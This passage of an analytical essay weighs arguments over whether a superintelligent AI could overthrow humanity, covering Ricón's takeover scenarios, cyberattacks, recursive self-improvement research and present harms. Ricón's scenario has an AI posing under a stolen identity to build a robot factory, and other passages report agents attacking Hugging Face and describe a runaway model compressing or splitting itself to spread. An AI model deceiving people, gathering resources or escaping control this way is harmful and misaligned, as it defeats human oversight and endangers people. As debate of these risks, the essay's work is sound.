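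### What greater intelligence might find

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think their case depends on nanotechnology. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare facing a superintelligence to playing chess against a far better program, where you can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat you. Someone in the tenth century listing ways to cool a room would not have thought of air conditioning, and people today may be missing options in the same way. On this view, showing that a particular plan would fail does little to weaken their case, because the AI would find a better one.

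The chess comparison misses Kelly's concern, because a chess program knows every rule and can play millions of practice games without touching a board. An AI designing an assembler would have neither advantage. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching webcam footage of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. Even if that is true, the AI couldn't tell from the frames whether Einstein or Newton was right, because the two theories predict nearly the same fall.

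Ricón also doubts that the world holds many more surprises like air conditioning, because we now know roughly what the laws of physics are. He does expect them in software. In 2021 researchers analyzed an attack that took over phones through an old image format. The attackers had used the format's instructions to build a working computer inside a picture file. A program can find tricks like this because it can simulate software exactly, so thinking about software is nearly the same as testing it.

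People can fear AI without believing that it could design everything in one attempt. If programs become as good as scientists and engineers at the whole job, including experiments and repairs, they could in principle make whatever people could have made. Human engineers built an atomic bomb in about three years through trial and error. An AI with laboratories and willing workers could do the same, and Kelly's argument would apply only to its speed. To answer this, Cantrill would have to insist that programs will never be able to do the whole job, which is his least supported premise.

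Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls the central thesis unproven and considers three questions open: how hard it is to give an AI acceptable goals, what will happen before the first superhuman system, and whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Cantrill's argument is mainly about the third question. The first two don't depend on whether programs can debug a server.

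### Ricón's scenarios without new physics

Ricón leaves out what skeptics find least believable by assuming that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, that the AI can't improve itself much, and that it is no more persuasive than the best human con artist. The resulting AI resembles a company the size of Google whose staff share their thoughts, forget nothing and think 100 times faster than people. He also assumes that safety work has failed and that someone has given the AI a destructive goal, so he isn't estimating how likely such an AI is.

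In one scenario, the AI sets up a real company under a stolen identity. It poses as a reclusive engineer with an inheritance and hires an assistant to handle all in-person tasks. The company buys parts and builds robots until its factory can run without people. Most of the staff would find their jobs unusual but interesting. None of this needs a scientific discovery.

Ricón acknowledges weak points in his scenario. The AI would need cooperative people or a large number of general-purpose robots, and he doubts that anyone can engineer great robots without trial and error and on-site experts. Staff would probably talk about how quickly the factory was progressing. Cantrill's claim matters more in this scenario than in one where a single clever molecule does everything, because Ricón's AI has to do years of ordinary engineering. But ordinary engineering is known to be possible. Companies are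 also trying to build general-purpose robots for their own reasons, so the AI might only have to wait for them to finish.

He recommends making AI safer and also making society harder to attack, for example through better cybersecurity and screening of DNA orders. One of his reviewers objected that this is like dealing with the risks of self-driving cars by building taller highway barriers. Fixing the car is cheaper if we know how, but barriers also protect people from bad human drivers.

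### Cyberattacks need no factory

A cyberattack is software, so the attacker can test it in seconds and copy it for almost nothing. In its 2026 evaluations, the UK's AI Security Institute found that AI models were rapidly getting better at carrying out cyberattacks on their own. Such attacks can also damage physical equipment. In 2010 investigators discovered Stuxnet, a program that had destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges.

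In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries about groups of agents like the ones from OpenAI that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He says that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's fear, without a published calculation behind it, but Cantrill's argument gives little reason to dismiss it, because the agents carried out the Hugging Face attack without physical bodies.

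Ricón thinks the size of AI models makes it hard for them to spread. GPT-3, a text model from 2020, needs about 350 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, so a runaway AI could copy itself only to large data centers, which are fairly well defended. His reviewers replied that a model could be compressed or split between sites. In one simulation, training large models over the internet took 1.3 to 3.5 times as long.

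Even a very destructive cyberattack wouldn't kill everyone, since people can disconnect machines and rebuild. But it could give an AI money, secrets and computing power, which would make it easier to hire people or seize factories.

### AI research as a special case

AI research is mostly software, so it avoids most of the delays in developing drugs and machines. Its main physical inputs are chips and electricity. Cantrill joked that an AI would want one of Oxide's racks for itself and would find it very hard to build. An AI may never need to build one, because companies are already building enormous data centers for AI.

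Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI that helps build better AI could cause self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even when the number of researchers and the supply of computers stay the same. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers can train an equally capable model with half as much computation.

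Let E be the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when efficiency is 1 percent higher. If E stays constant, then

new growth rate ÷ old growth rate = (new efficiency ÷ old efficiency)^(E − 1)

E combines two effects. Past discoveries can make further ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find the next improvement. When efficiency doubles, growth becomes about 15 percent faster if E is 1.2 and about 13 percent slower if E is 0.8. In the slower case, the process gradually fades.

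Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that acceleration in AI progress becomes self-sustaining when each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that the actual figure has been around 9 percent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9 percent compounds to a factor of 2.4 and 15 percent to a factor of 4. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. They call the calculation rough and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

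Two of the possible bottlenecks they list fit the claim about engineering. AI may lack the research taste for some parts of the job, and experiments use a lot of computing. By one estimate they cite, 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and similar work instead of final training runs. AI might also speed up only the easy parts. Code that already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency can't become more than twice as fast, so rapid progress there would soon end.

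In the same month, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen". This doesn't necessarily contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because AI can speed up AI research well before the effect is strong enough to continue without more people and chips. But Amodei's essay doesn't include measurements of how strong the effect is.

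Better evidence came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's models, computing and staff. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before since October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. It found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next year. But it said that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help.

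The 1.9 figure is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Most of the tests have clear answers. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, progress increased by much less than their productivity did, which is what a bottleneck would produce. But the figure comes from informal polls about the newest model, and people often overestimate how much a tool helps them.

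People can also create a bottleneck on purpose. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei announced in late November that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and he proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

### Which forecasts the claim moves

The claim about engineering matters most to forecasts that depend on slow physical work.

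| Forecast | What has to happen outside a computer | How far the claim should delay it |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Trials in patients | Years |
| New kinds of machine | Prototypes, tests and repairs | Months to years, less as robots and simulations improve |
| Chip plants and other factories | Construction, equipment and training of staff | Years |
| Software | Mostly review and decisions by people | Little, unless people insist on checking everything |
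| Mathematics | Almost nothing | Hardly at all |
| Persuasion | People have to read or listen | Little |

Persuasion may have its own limits. Ricón doubts that anyone could talk a nation into caring only about paperclips, and points out that advertisers have long had good reasons to look for irresistible techniques but haven't found any. But a limit on how far words can influence people is unrelated to the need for laboratories or manual skill.

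Forecasts of fast and slow AI progress can both be right if they concern different kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones did not, perhaps because nobody had collected the data that other kinds of work require. Someone could therefore reasonably expect AI to transform programming within two years but new cancer drugs to take ten. This gap may not last, because revenue from software pays for chips, robots and laboratories, which would relieve some of the physical limits.

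### Present harms

Another reason Cantrill rejects talk of extinction is that he thinks it lets people ignore the harms AI already does. If everyone is going to die anyway, he suggests, unfair decisions about people's lives can seem unimportant. He also thinks enforcing and expanding existing rules, such as those on bioweapons research and self-driving cars, would reduce whatever extinction risk there is.

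He is right that a distant danger doesn't excuse a present injustice. But the importance of present harms doesn't affect how likely extinction is, and a society can work on both. Worrying about one also may not displace worrying about the other. In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The study measured opinions, not whether politicians and funders have enough time and money for both.

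Some policies would help with both kinds of harm. A rule requiring companies to report incidents involving their agents would cover a leak of medical records as well as an attempt to seize a data center. Other policies involve a trade-off. A pause in AI development might prevent a catastrophe but delay useful drugs, and Cantrill fears that enforcing a pause would require authoritarian powers. To decide whether a pause is worth those drawbacks, a government would need to estimate how much risk it would remove, and the difficulty of building a server is only part of the evidence for that estimate.
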